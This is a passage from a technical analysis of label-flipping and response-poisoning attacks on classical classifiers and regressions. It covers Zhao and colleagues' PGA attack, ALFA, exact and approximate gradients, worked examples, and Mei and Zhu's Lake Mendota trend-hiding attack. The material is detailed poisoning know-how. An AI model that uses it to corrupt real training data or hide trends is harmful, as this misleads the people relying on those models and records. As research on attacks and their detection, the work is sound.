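| R | (0.05, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| P and R | (−0.15, −0.40) | 0.35 | 2 |
| Q and R | (−0.15, 0.40) | 0.35 | 2 |
| P and Q | (−0.05, 0) | 1 | 3 |

With a budget of two, the attacker should flip P and Q. Suppose the random start flips P and R instead. The gradient for P, Q and R is then (0.10, 0.72, 0.62), so Q's score gains on P's and usually overtakes it. The attacker now flips Q and R, and by symmetry the gradient becomes (0.72, 0.10, 0.62), so P's score gains on Q's. With a step size of 0.1, z eventually alternates between (0.54, 0.51, 0.96) and (0.51, 0.54, 0.96). R's score stays near 1 because its gradient is large in both states. The search never flips P and Q together, and it continues until it reaches the iteration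 limit. The exact projection leads to the same kind of cycle.

A different start solves the problem at once. With probability one third, R gets the lowest of the three random scores, and the first rounding then flips P and Q. The cosine is now 1 and the gradient is zero, so the labels stay as they are.

The gradient is also zero when no labels are flipped. The cosine is then at its minimum of −1, so a small turn of w in any direction leaves it unchanged to first order. An availability attack that started from the original labels would therefore never move, so it needs the random start. Even a random start can fail with a budget of one, because a run that starts by flipping R leaves the direction of w unchanged and stays stuck there.

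Zhao and colleagues handled the dependence on the starting point by running PGA 50 times for each attack and reporting the best run. They do not say how they chose the best run or how much the runs differed. They also gave their random baseline 50 attempts. With three points, 50 starts would almost certainly include a good one, but with 100 points and 20 flips they cover only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of flips, so a good result depends on the gradient.

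Each run returns the labels from its last iteration, even if an earlier set had a higher cosine. The attacker could keep the best set without extra training, because the cosine can be computed from the weights from step 7. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues' alfa-cr does something similar. It stores the best fractional labels found so far and, at regular intervals, converts them into hard flips, one more each time, until it has used up the budget.

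Zhao and colleagues call the resulting attacks near-optimal, but the method does not guarantee how close they come to the best set of flips. Comparing them with that set soon becomes impractical, because finding it by exhaustive search takes too long. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tried to find the best 20 flips among 300 labels by checking every combination, and stopped the program after a month on a 12-core workstation.

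### What an iteration costs

Training the classifier takes most of the time in each iteration, since the gradient, projection and sorting require much less computation. A full attack with 50 restarts can require up to 50 · tₘₐₓ training runs. The greedy attack in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* requires 1,810 runs for 20 flips among 100 points. PGA with 50 restarts reaches that number if each restart trains about 36 classifiers. The greedy attack's number of runs grows quickly on larger problems, reaching 180,100 for 200 flips among 1,000 points. The limit on PGA's training runs does not depend on the size of the data or the budget, though a larger problem may take more iterations to reach a good solution.

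ALFA solves a quadratic and a linear optimisation problem in each iteration, and both grow with the training set. The original version includes every training point twice, once with each label. Zhao and colleagues report, without giving running times, that PGA scales significantly better because each iteration only trains a linear classifier, which the LIBLINEAR library does very efficiently. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert reported that ALFA usually converged in 5 to 10 iterations and took about 3 seconds on 300 points in unoptimised MATLAB code. ALFA also always starts from the same point, so it does not need 50 restarts.

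Part of ALFA's disadvantage may come from the general-purpose solvers in its original implementation. If all label flips count equally against the attacker's budget, the attacker can solve the linear problem by sorting. The quadratic problem is ordinary SVM training on twice as many points, each with its own weight. A version of ALFA built on a fast SVM library could narrow the gap considerably.

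PGA's advantage shrinks when the victim uses a kernel. LIBLINEAR trains only linear models, so the attacker has to solve a quadratic problem with n dual variables in every iteration. For alfa-cr, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues suggest starting each training run from the previous dual variables, which saves time when the solution has changed only slightly. This should also help PGA in iterations that change only a few flips.

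## The gradient through a trained SVM or logistic regression

Each step of the search needs the slope of the cosine with respect to every score in z. Zhao and colleagues obtain it from the chain rule. A score changes a label, the label changes the trained weights, and the weights change the cosine, so the slope is a product of three derivatives:

∂U/∂zᵢ = (∂U/∂w) · (∂w/∂y′ᵢ) · (∂y′ᵢ/∂zᵢ)

Here U is the cosine between w and w*. The factor on the right is −2yᵢ, because y′ᵢ = yᵢ(1 − 2zᵢ). The factor on the left is also simple. If u and u* are w and w* scaled to length 1, then

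g = ∂U/∂w = (u* − U·u) / ‖w‖

The vector g is perpendicular to w, because lengthening w does not change the cosine, and g points toward the side of w where w* lies.

The middle factor is hard to compute because no formula gives w in terms of the labels. The weights come from a minimisation, and a small change to one label moves the minimum, which changes the margin of every other point and possibly its dual variable. An attacker could nudge each label in turn and retrain, but that takes n training runs for every step of the search, or 4,601 runs on Spambase, an e-mail collection on which Zhao and colleagues tested their attack.

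### Holding the dual variables fixed

Zhao and colleagues avoid the retraining with an approximation. They take the formula w = Σⱼ αⱼy′ⱼxⱼ and differentiate it as if the dual variables were constants, which leaves

∂w/∂y′ᵢ ≈ αᵢxᵢ

Multiplying the three factors gives the slope for one score:

∂U/∂zᵢ ≈ −2yᵢαᵢ · xᵢᵀg = −(2yᵢαᵢ/‖w‖) · (u*ᵀxᵢ − U·uᵀxᵢ)

The term u*ᵀxᵢ is the target model's output at point i, up to scale. A score therefore tends to rise where the target model's prediction differs from the original label, and it rises faster where the dual variable is large. After training, the attacker has every quantity in the formula, so computing the whole gradient takes one pass over the data.

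Mei and Zhu had used the same simplification in their attack on SVMs. They state that the data determine each αᵢ but then differentiate as though it were constant. For logistic regression, they did the full calculation. Zhao and colleagues thus had an example of exact differentiation but applied the simplification to all their victim models.

### The exact derivative for an SVM

The product rule shows what is missing:

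∂w/∂y′ᵢ = αᵢxᵢ + Σⱼ (∂αⱼ/∂y′ᵢ) y′ⱼxⱼ

The shortcut drops the sum, which Xiao, Biggio and colleagues compute in alfa-cr, their gradient attack, using a method that Biggio and colleagues used in 2012 to place malicious points. They start from the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the minimum of the training problem. For the margin vectors, these conditions require y′ⱼf(xⱼ) = 1. Because their SVM does not penalise the bias, the conditions also require Σⱼ αⱼy′ⱼ = 0. Zhao and colleagues do not have this second condition because they include the bias in w, which is penalised.

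Suppose one label changes so little that no margin, error or reserve vector changes group. The dual variables of the reserve and error vectors then stay at 0 and C, respectively. Only the bias and the dual variables of the margin vectors can change, and they must keep every margin vector on the edge of the margin and the label-weighted sum of the dual variables at zero. This gives one linear equation for each margin vector and one for the sum, with equally many unknowns. The matrix contains the similarities between the margin vectors, signed by their labels. The right-hand side gives how far the label change alone would push each margin vector off the edge. Solving the system gives the derivatives ∂αⱼ/∂y′ᵢ that the shortcut sets to zero, along with the change in the bias.

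In an SVM without a bias, a small change to the label of an error vector does not alter the output at any margin vector, because the margin vectors' coefficients adjust to compensate. The exact derivative is therefore αᵢ times the component of xᵢ orthogonal to all the margin vectors, whereas the shortcut uses all of xᵢ.

In the four-point example, with inputs −3, −1, 1 and 3 and C = 1, flipping both inner labels gives w = 1/3. The outer points are then on the edge of the margin and keep w fixed. If the attacker gradually moves one inner label all the way back to its original value, the outer points' dual variables shrink, but w stays at 1/3 throughout. The exact derivative is correctly zero, whereas the shortcut gives a derivative of size 1 and predicts that undoing the flip would raise w by 2.

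*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) reports an experiment that comes close to testing the shortcut. An influence function uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective, to estimate how the trained weights respond to a change in the weight of one training point. The hinge loss is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it is undefined. If it is set to zero there too, only the penalty contributes to the Hessian, and the estimate for deleting an error vector simply removes its term αᵢyᵢxᵢ from the weights, with all other dual variables fixed. Koh and Liang did this for a linear SVM that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, deleted the 100 most influential points one at a time and retrained. The estimated changes were considerably larger than the real ones. When they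 used a slightly rounded hinge in the influence calculation, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.95. They deleted points rather than flipping labels, but the overestimate has the same cause as in the four-point example.

The exact derivative holds only while the three groups stay the same. Biggio and colleagues found it difficult in general to determine how large a step keeps the groups the same, and used a small constant step. A real flip changes a label by 2, which usually moves at least the flipped point into another group.

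### The exact derivative for logistic regression

Logistic regression has no groups, so one formula covers every point. Write σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) and mⱼ = y′ⱼwᵀxⱼ. At the minimum, the derivative of the training objective is zero:

F(w, y′) = w − C Σⱼ σ(−mⱼ) y′ⱼxⱼ = 0

The implicit function theorem applies to equations like this one, which fix w without giving a formula for it. If the matrix ∂F/∂w is invertible, w is a differentiable function of the labels near the solution, and

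∂w/∂y′ᵢ = −(∂F/∂w)⁻¹ · ∂F/∂y′ᵢ

The matrix ∂F/∂w is the Hessian. For labels of +1 and −1 it equals

H = I + C Σⱼ σ(mⱼ)σ(−mⱼ) xⱼxⱼᵀ

The identity matrix I comes from the penalty and guarantees that H has an inverse. In ∂F/∂y′ᵢ the label appears twice, once as the factor y′ᵢ and once inside mᵢ, so the product rule gives

∂F/∂y′ᵢ = −C[σ(−mᵢ) − mᵢσ(mᵢ)σ(−mᵢ)] xᵢ

Since αᵢ = Cσ(−mᵢ), the result is

∂w/∂y′ᵢ = αᵢ (1 − mᵢσ(mᵢ)) H⁻¹xᵢ

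The shortcut uses αᵢxᵢ instead. It omits the inverse Hessian, which accounts for how all the dual variables respond as the weights move, and the bracketed factor, which accounts for how αᵢ changes directly with its own label.

The inverse Hessian reduces how far the parameters move in directions where the training data vary a lot, because the other training points constrain them more there. Koh and Liang tested the effect of removing it, again on handwritten 1s and 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images is never negative. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image with the test image's label therefore appeared to help the prediction, and every image with the other label appeared to harm it. In fact, many of the harmful images had the same label as the test image.

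The bracket becomes negative when mᵢ exceeds about 1.28. For points that the model classifies with more confidence than that, the exact derivative and the shortcut differ in sign even before H⁻¹ comes in. (With the squared loss, too, the shortcut can have the wrong sign.)

Both corrections get smaller as C decreases, because the weights shrink towards zero, the margins mᵢ shrink with them, and H approaches the identity matrix. For an SVM with a small enough C, as in the three-point example, the shortcut is exact. It is least accurate for lightly penalised models, which fit their labels closely.

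Speed is a weak reason for using the shortcut with logistic regression. Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, state that the computation needed to invert the Hessian grows with the cube of the number of weights, which makes inversion impractical for large neural networks. They also describe a faster method, in which the attacker solves the single system Hv = g instead of computing the inverse. Every entry of the gradient is then a product of the form xᵢᵀv, so the attacker needs to solve only one system for all the labels. Spambase has 57 features, so with the bias the system has 58 equations, and solving it is trivial compared with training. The exact method requires accurate training, because the formula assumes that F is zero. For networks that never reach an exact minimum, Muñoz-González and colleagues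 run a limited number of training steps and differentiate backwards through them.

### A small change of label is not a flip

Even an exact gradient describes only the effect of an infinitesimal change, whereas a flipped label jumps directly from one value to the other. Suppose that a logistic regression model with C = 1 has an output of 4 at a point labelled +1. With the weights held fixed, the point pushes them along x with strength y′σ(−4y′), where y′ is the label. This strength is 0.018 at y′ = 1. It rises to 0.060 at y′ = 0.5, because the margin 4y′ falls from 4 to 2, but at y′ = −1 it is −0.982. The exact derivative at y′ = 1 correctly captures the initial increase but not the large reversal that follows.

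Koh and Liang connect the two labels differently. They keep both labels intact and gradually shift weight from the loss on one to the loss on the other. They recommend this for discrete changes but did not test it on attacks. For logistic regression, the gradients of the two losses always differ by yᵢxᵢ, so the estimated effect of flipping label i on the trained weights is −C·yᵢ·H⁻¹xᵢ, and the dual variable no longer appears in the formula.

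The four-point example now uses logistic regression with C = 1 and no bias. Training on the clean labels gives w = 0.92. The table compares three predictions of the change in w from flipping one label with the actual change after retraining.

| Label flipped | Actual change | Fixed-α shortcut | Exact label derivative | Shifting weight between losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner point (x = 1) | −0.33 | −0.57 | −0.08 | −0.42 |
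| Outer point (x = 3) | −0.75 | −0.35 | +0.24 | −1.25 |

Flipping the outer point does more damage, but that point ranks first only in the last column. The exact label derivative even has the wrong sign for it. So exact differentiation would not necessarily have improved PGA's choice of flips, as long as the labels themselves took fractional values. Zhao and colleagues do not compare their gradient with any alternative.

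Later label attacks adopted the difference between losses. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) ranks training points by how much flipping each label is estimated to affect a test point's loss, flips the top-ranked label, and recomputes the estimates before choosing the next. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) adds up the estimates over several points to look for a small set of labels that would change a given prediction if flipped.

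### The blind spot at reserve vectors

The exact derivative for an SVM, like the shortcut, is zero at every reserve vector. In the linear system of Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, every term on the right-hand side for label i has αᵢ as a factor, except one that appears only when point i is a margin vector. A reserve vector has αᵢ = 0 and is not a margin vector, so the right-hand side is zero and so is the derivative.

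This is correct for small changes. An outer point in the four-point example has a margin of 3 under the clean SVM, so its label could fall from 1 to 1/3 before the point had any loss. A full flip would give it a loss of 4 with the weights held fixed. The clean model's gradient is thus zero at the two labels that an attacker should flip.

A search that starts from the true labels, as alfa-cr does, can change only the labels of support vectors in its first step. Biggio and colleagues met the same problem with injected points and warned that the attack stops making progress if an attack point becomes a reserve vector. PGA starts from random scores. If the random start flips the label of a reserve vector, the point usually ends up on the wrong side of the boundary and its dual variable rises to C. The gradient can then raise or lower its score.

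Other flips can also make such a point affect the trained model, because contradictory labels tend to shorten w, which widens the margin. In the four-point example, flipping any one label triples the margin's width, so that both outer points lie on its edge or beyond it. On larger data sets, a few flips may not reach the most distant points, which often do the most damage.

The blind spot helps to explain why Zhao and colleagues needed many restarts. With 100 points and a budget of 20, a random start has a 3.8 per cent chance of flipping both vectors in a given pair of reserve vectors, and a 0.7 per cent chance of flipping all three in a given trio. Over 50 starts, the chance of doing so at least once is 86 per cent for the pair but only 30 per cent for the trio. Fifty starts can therefore easily miss an effective attack that depends on several distant points all being flipped at the start.

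In logistic regression, unlike in an SVM, αᵢ is never zero, so the shortcut always gives a distant point some weight. But the weight may be tiny. At a margin of 10 and C = 1, αᵢ is about 0.00005, and the score hardly changes. Smoothing the hinge has a similar effect on an SVM, but only if the smoothing is heavy. The version that Koh and Liang found most accurate follows the hinge so closely that its slope at a margin of 2 is practically zero.

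The blind spot comes from the way PGA and alfa-cr relax the labels, and a different relaxation would have avoided it even for SVMs. An attack can include every point with both labels and shift weight between the two losses, as ALFA did in 2012. The flipped copy of a reserve vector has a loss that is not flat, so it affects the model's parameters as soon as it receives any weight.

### Kernels and explicit feature maps

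For a kernel SVM, the derivative involves the transformed inputs φ(x), whose inner products the kernel K supplies. Training solves the dual problem, which never uses φ itself:

minimise ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ y′ᵢy′ⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) − Σᵢ αᵢ, with 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C

The weight vector is w = Σᵢ αᵢy′ᵢφ(xᵢ), so the shortcut gives ∂w/∂y′ᵢ ≈ αᵢφ(xᵢ). To use this approximation as Zhao and colleagues do, the attacker must write φ(xᵢ) out as a list of numbers.

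For polynomial kernels this is possible. With two inputs, the kernel (1 + xᵀx′)² corresponds to six features:

φ(x) = (1, √2·x₁, √2·x₂, x₁², x₂², √2·x₁x₂)

The inner product of φ(x) and φ(x′) equals the kernel exactly, so the feature map adds no error. The only difficulty is that φ(x) can be very long. A polynomial of degree 2 on Spambase's 57 inputs has 1,711 features. On 300 inputs, the number in Zhao and colleagues' largest data set, degree 2 gives 45,451 features and degree 3 gives about 4.6 million.

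For the RBF kernel, K(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), Zhao and colleagues use the same random Fourier features from which they build w*. The method works because the kernel depends only on the difference between the inputs, and by Bochner's theorem such a kernel is an average of waves:

K(x, x′) = average of cos(ωᵀ(x − x′)) over random vectors ω

The entries of ω follow a normal distribution with variance 2γ. Because cos(a − b) = cos a·cos b + sin a·sin b, the inner product of the sine and cosine features from q random vectors, divided by q, estimates this average. *Random features for Grassmannian kernel approximation with bounded rank-one projections* (2026) explains that random features make the kernel machine linear, and the learner no longer has to store a similarity for every pair of training points. The attacker can therefore go back to a fast linear solver for PGA.

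Zhao and colleagues' printed formula for the feature vector omits the necessary factor of 1/√q. The inner product is then about q times the kernel, which has the same effect on training as multiplying C by q. Their own code probably included the factor, but a program that followed the printed formula would train a model with far weaker regularisation than intended.

The estimate for a single pair of points is unbiased, and its standard deviation with q random vectors is (1 − K²)/√(2q). For distant points, where K is close to zero, this is 0.07 with 100 vectors and 0.02 with 1,000. *On the Error of Random Fourier Features* (2015) compares the two main variants of the method and finds that the more widely used one, which adds a random shift inside a single cosine, has the higher variance for this kernel. Zhao and colleagues use the other variant, which pairs sines with cosines.

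Guarantees that cover all pairs at once are much more demanding. *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes the bound that Rahimi and Recht proved in 2007, with a constant that later work reduced from 256 to 66:

P(largest error ≥ ε) ≤ 66 · (s·d/ε)² · exp(−Dε²/(8(k + 2)))

Here k is the number of inputs, D = 2q the number of features, d the diameter of the region that contains the data, and s² the average squared length of ω. With 14 inputs, each scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and γ = 0.1, the bound requires about 236,000 features to guarantee with 99 per cent probability that no error reaches 0.1. The typical error for one pair is already below 0.1 with only 200 features. According to *Scalable and Adaptive Distribution Regression via Random Features* (2026), the largest error shrinks in proportion to √(log D / D), so halving it takes somewhat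 more than four times as many features.

These errors enter the attack through the target weights and the gradient. If the attacker also trains on the random features, the errors also enter through the dual variables, and a point near the edge of the margin may be a reserve vector in the approximate model but not in the victim. Zhao and colleagues do not report how many random vectors they drew or how much the flips depended on the draw.

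The attacker could in fact avoid the approximation. Let h(x) be the target model's output w*ᵀφ(x). The slope for one score is then

∂U/∂zᵢ ≈ −(2yᵢαᵢ/‖w‖) · (h(xᵢ)/‖w*‖ − U·f(xᵢ)/‖w‖)

The formula requires only the two models' outputs at the training point, the lengths of their weight vectors and the cosine between those vectors. If the target is itself a kernel SVM, the attacker can compute all of these from sums of kernel values without writing down φ. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues calculate the cosine this way for alfa-tilt. Random features save time and memory on large data sets, but the objective of Zhao and colleagues does not require them.

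## Least squares and linear regression

The least-squares SVM (LS-SVM) needs no approximate gradient, because a formula gives its trained weights directly. For labels of +1 and −1, its loss (1 − yf)² equals (y − f)², so training is ridge regression with the labels as responses. Setting the derivative to zero gives a system of linear equations with the solution

w = Ay′, where A = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ

The matrix X has one row per training input, and λ is the penalty strength. In the loss Zhao and colleagues give, λ is 1/(2C). But their equations for the dual variables, (Q + C⁻¹I)α = 1, imply λ = 1/C, which corresponds to a loss with an extra factor of one half. Computing the attack with one convention and training with the other makes the penalty wrong by a factor of two.

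### A constant derivative

The attacker changes only y′, so the matrix A, which depends on the inputs and the penalty, stays the same throughout the attack. Let aᵢ be its i-th column, (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹xᵢ. Flipping label i changes the weights by exactly −2yᵢaᵢ, whatever the other labels are. The derivative of w with respect to the score zᵢ is the same constant vector, so it predicts the effect of a whole flip as accurately as that of a tiny label change. For logistic regression, even the exact label derivative could not predict both equally well. The gradient of the cosine still varies during the search because it depends on the current w, but the attacker can compute it exactly too.

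Retraining takes very little computation once the attacker has computed A. On Spambase, A has 58 rows and 4,601 columns, so updating the weights after a label flip takes 58 additions. In every iteration, PGA as Zhao and colleagues describe it solves a system with one equation per training point, then applies the fixed-α shortcut to the result.

The formula also gives a bound on how far the attack can move the weights. Flipping B labels changes the label vector by a vector of length 2√B. Multiplying by A scales a vector's length by at most 1/(2√λ), because each singular value s of X becomes s/(s² + λ) in A. So B flips can move the weights by at most √(B/λ). A stronger penalty lowers this bound, but it also shrinks the clean weights that the attacker has to overcome.

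With a kernel, the predictions are still linear in the labels. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) gives the standard solution, in which the output at x is a sum of kernel values k(x, xᵢ) with coefficients (K + λI)⁻¹y′. Here K holds the kernel values between training points, and the paper writes nλ where this report writes λ. An attacker can therefore compute the exact effect of each flip on any prediction without random Fourier features. Explicit solutions are also useful in theoretical work on poisoning. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) uses regression on labels of +1 and −1 to analyse a backdoor attack in which the attacker adds a signal to some of the points labelled −1 and flips their labels.

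The two forms of the loss, (1 − yf)² and (y − f)², agree only when the label y is +1 or −1. If the label is 0, the first form equals 1 whatever the output f is, so the point has no effect on training, whereas the second pulls the output towards 0. If an attacker relaxes the first form and differentiates exactly, the derivative with respect to label i is (1 − 2mᵢ)aᵢ, where mᵢ is the margin yᵢf(xᵢ). This derivative has the wrong sign for every point with a margin above one half. Relaxing the second form gives aᵢ, which is correct for whole flips.

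### A four-point example

Zhao and colleagues do not use the linear formula. The following calculation is not from their paper, but anyone can check it by hand. Let the inputs be 1, 2, −1 and −3 with labels 1, 1, −1 and −1, and let λ = 1 with no intercept. The squared inputs add up to 15, so

w = (1 + 2 + 1 + 3) / (15 + 1) = 7/16

Flipping the label of x = −3 changes its contribution from 3 to −3 and gives w = 1/16. All four predictions still match the original labels. If the attacker also flips the label of x = 2, w falls to −3/16 and all four predictions are wrong.

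An attacker using the fixed-α shortcut would not arrive at these flips. The shortcut sets the derivative of w with respect to label i to αᵢxᵢ, where αᵢ = (1 − mᵢ)/λ for the squared loss. The table compares the shortcut's predictions at the clean weights with the actual effect of each flip.

| Input | Margin | α | Actual change in w | Change predicted by the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7/16 | 9/16 | −2/16 | −18/16 |
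| 2 | 14/16 | 2/16 | −4/16 | −8/16 |
| −1 | 7/16 | 9/16 | −2/16 | −18/16 |
| −3 | 21/16 | −5/16 | −6/16 | +30/16 |

The shortcut ranks the points in reverse order. It even predicts that flipping x = −3, the most damaging single flip, would raise w.

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) explains that the squared loss weights each point by its prediction error, which is why the shortcut fails. The clean model's output at x = −3 is −21/16, which overshoots the label of −1, so the point already pulls w down with a contribution of −15/16. Flipping the label gives the point a large error in the other direction, and its contribution becomes −57/16 rather than the +15/16 that the shortcut assumes. The other points' contributions grow in response and offset most of the change.

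With only one weight, the cosine has zero slope, so PGA could not move in this example even with an exact derivative. With more weights, the same error lowers the search's scores for points that the model classifies correctly by a wide margin, which are often the ones worth flipping. A random start can help, as with the reserve vectors of an SVM, because once x = −3 has the wrong label, its dual variable is 19/16 and the shortcut correctly favours keeping the flip. The shortcut becomes accurate as the penalty grows, as with logistic regression.

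### When fractional flips gain nothing

PGA searches over fractional flips and then rounds them, which can lose some of the search's gains. For an LS-SVM and a suitable objective, the best fractional solution is no better than the best set of whole flips. Suppose the attacker wants to maximise the squared error on a test set, Σₖ(tₖ − wᵀxₖ)², where tₖ is the true label of test point k. This error is convex in w, and w is a linear function of z plus a constant, so the error is also convex in z.

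The relaxed scores satisfy 0 ≤ zᵢ ≤ 1 and Σᵢ zᵢ ≤ B, which describes a polytope, a region with flat sides and corners. If B is a whole number, every corner consists of zeros and ones. To see why, suppose that a point in the region has a fractional entry:

- If it has two fractional entries, raising one and lowering the other by the same small amount keeps the sum unchanged. So does the opposite change. The point lies midway between the two results and is not a corner.
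- If it has only one, the sum of the entries is not a whole number, so it is below B. The attacker can move that entry slightly up or down, and again the point is not a corner.

A convex function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, because every point is a weighted average of the corners and the function's value there is at most the same weighted average of its values at the corners. Some set of whole flips therefore achieves the maximum of the relaxed problem. The proof works for any convex test loss, including the hinge and logistic losses, as long as the victim trains with squared loss. It does not cover the number of wrong predictions, which is not a convex function of the weights.

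Finding the optimal corner means maximising a convex quadratic function over vectors of zeros and ones, which is NP-hard in general. The case of a single test point is easy, because each flip shifts the output there by a fixed amount. The attacker sorts the labels by that amount and finds the B flips that lower the output most and the B that raise it most, leaving out any that work in the wrong direction. The attacker then keeps whichever set gives the larger error. Such a rule works for an LS-SVM with any penalty, but for the SVM only with a very strong one.

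Gradient ascent can miss an optimum that sorting would find. Suppose there are two training points, x = 2 with label −1 and x = 3 with label +1, again with λ = 1 and no intercept. The attacker may flip one label and wants a large squared error at x = 4, whose true label is +1.

| Label flipped | w | Output at x = 4 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/14 | 2/7 | 0.51 |
| x = 2 | 5/14 | 10/7 | 0.18 |
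| x = 3 | −5/14 | −10/7 | 5.90 |

A search that starts close to the label flip at x = 2 stays there, because any small permitted move away from it lowers the error. The resulting error is smaller than it would be with no attack, and the prediction is still correct. This happens because squared loss counts an output of 10/7 as an error when the label is 1.

Zhao and colleagues maximise the cosine with the target weights, which is not convex, but whole flips are still optimal when the budget is small. Let u* be the target direction, and suppose that every allowed set of whole flips gives a cosine of at most −c for some c > 0. Each resulting weight vector w then satisfies −wᵀu* ≥ c‖w‖, which defines a convex cone. Weighted averages of these vectors lie in the same cone, so no fractional solution can have a cosine above −c. In an availability attack, where the cosine starts at −1, fractional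 flips therefore gain nothing while the budget is too small to rotate the weight vector by 90°.

In ridge regression, fractional label flips can bring the weights closer to a target direction than any real attack can. Let the inputs be (1, 0) and (0, 1), both labelled +1, with ridge penalty λ = 1 and target direction (0, 1). The clean weights are (1/2, 1/2), whose cosine with the target is 0.71. Flipping the first label gives (−1/2, 1/2), with the same cosine. Half a flip, which sets that label to 0, gives (0, 1/2) and a cosine of 1. No real attack can achieve this, because each label must be +1 or −1.

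### Real-valued responses

The "LR" in Zhao and colleagues' results stands for logistic regression, which is a classifier. They tested no regression with real-valued responses. The abbreviation is easily misread because other poisoning papers, such as *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), use it for linear regression.

Mei and Zhu had attacked linear regression two years earlier. Their learner uses ordinary least squares, which minimises the squared error without a penalty. The attacker leaves the inputs alone and replaces the responses y with y + δ, where δ may contain any real numbers. The fitted coefficients are

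β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ(y + δ)

The attacker wants to remove or reverse one coefficient, such as the slope of a trend, with the smallest possible label change δ. Let β₁ be the coefficient's original value and aᵀ the row of (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ that computes it. The attack changes the coefficient to β₁ + aᵀδ. Setting it to zero requires aᵀδ = −β₁, and any larger change in the same direction reverses its sign.

If the cost is the sum of squares, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the answer. It states that |aᵀδ| ≤ ‖a‖‖δ‖, so the length of δ must be at least |β₁|/‖a‖. A vector reaches this minimum only if it is parallel to a:

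δ = −β₁a / ‖a‖²

This is the ℓ2 attack. It changes every response that has any influence on the coefficient, in proportion to that influence.

The ℓ1 attack minimises the sum of the absolute changes to the responses. Since |aᵀδ| is at most the largest |aᵢ| times this sum, the attacker reaches the minimum by changing only the response with the largest |aᵢ|, which moves by −β₁/aᵢ. If several responses tie for the largest |aᵢ|, the attacker can choose any of them.

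For a straight line fitted to points over time, aᵢ is (xᵢ − x̄)/Σⱼ(xⱼ − x̄)², where x̄ is the mean of the inputs. The first and last points therefore have the most influence on the slope. If x runs from 1 to 5 and y falls from 5 to 1, the slope is −1.

| | Change δ | New responses | Sum of absolute changes | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 attack | (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2) | (3, 3, 3, 3, 3) | 6 | 10 |
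| ℓ1 attack | (0, 0, 0, 0, 5) | (5, 4, 3, 2, 6) | 5 | 25 |

Both sets of new responses have a fitted slope of exactly zero. The trend has disappeared from the first set, but the first four points of the second set still show it, even though the fitted line does not.

The ℓ2 attack leaves every residual, the gap between a response and its fitted value, unchanged, because the vector a is a combination of the columns of X and the regression fits the change perfectly. An analyst looking for unusually large residuals would therefore see no difference after the attack. The ℓ1 attack does change the residuals, although the fitted line moves towards the altered point and hides part of the change. In the five-point example, the last residual rises by 2 rather than 5.

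### The ice on Lake Mendota

Mei and Zhu tried both attacks on climate data. Lake Mendota in Wisconsin freezes every winter, and their data give the number of frozen days for each year from 1900 to 2000, 101 values in all. Ordinary least squares finds a slope of −0.1 days per year, which indicates a warming trend. Their imagined attacker wants to hide it by raising the slope to zero. (The printed constraint for the experiment requires a slope of at most zero, which the original data already satisfy. The stated goal and the results make clear that they meant at least zero.)

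Both attacks made the fitted line flat. The ℓ2 attack tilted all the data slightly, while the ℓ1 attack raised only the last value. Their sizes follow from the formulas above, since the squared distances of the years from 1950 add up to 85,850 and the most distant years are 50 away. The sizes are approximate because the slope of −0.1 is rounded.

| | Years changed | Largest change | Sum of absolute changes | Sum of squares |
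|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 attack | 100 | 5 days | 255 days | 859 |
| ℓ1 attack | 1 | 172 days | 172 days | 29,500 |

In the ℓ2 attack, the changes run from −5 days in 1900 to +5 days in 2000, with no change in 1950. Their average size is about two and a half days. Zhu (2018), in *Machine Teaching and its Applications*, plots the altered data on the same axis as the originals, from 40 to 140 days, but extends the axis to 300 days for the ℓ1 attack.

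The single large change is implausible given the lake's history. According to *History of Ice Freezing and Thawing on Lake Mendota*, an online record that goes back to 1852, the longest ice cover lasted 161 days, in the winter of 1880–81, and the average is 102. The attacker would have to add more than 161 days to one winter. A simple range check would catch this, but not the ℓ2 attack, whose changes are small compared with the ordinary variation between winters. The ℓ2 attacker, however, needs write access to a century of records, and a comparison with an independent copy would show that nearly every entry had been altered.

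A range check cannot detect flipped labels, because every label is still +1 or −1. A flipped label can look suspicious only when compared with its input.

### Later attacks that change only responses

*Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits* (Ma, Jun and colleagues, 2018) is the closest successor to Mei and Zhu's regression attack. It studies an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among several options after seeing some information about the situation. In the main example, a news site picks an article for each visitor and records a reward of 1 if the visitor clicks on it and 0 otherwise. For each article, the algorithm predicts the reward from the visitor's features by ridge regression and adds a bonus if it has rarely shown that article to similar visitors. It then displays the article with the highest total. The attacker alters the recorded rewards before the site's next update so that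 a chosen kind of visitor will see a chosen article.

The predicted rewards are linear in the recorded ones, and the bonus does not depend on rewards, so requiring the target article to beat each of the others by a fixed margin gives a set of linear inequalities. Minimising the sum of squared changes subject to these inequalities is a convex quadratic program, which standard solvers handle reliably. In 100 simulated trials with five options, the attacker always targeted the option the algorithm rated lowest, and every attack succeeded. The median length of the change vector was 26 per cent of the length of the reward vector. Ma and colleagues take this to mean that an attacker must change about 26 per cent of the rewards, but a ratio of lengths does not measure how many rewards changed.

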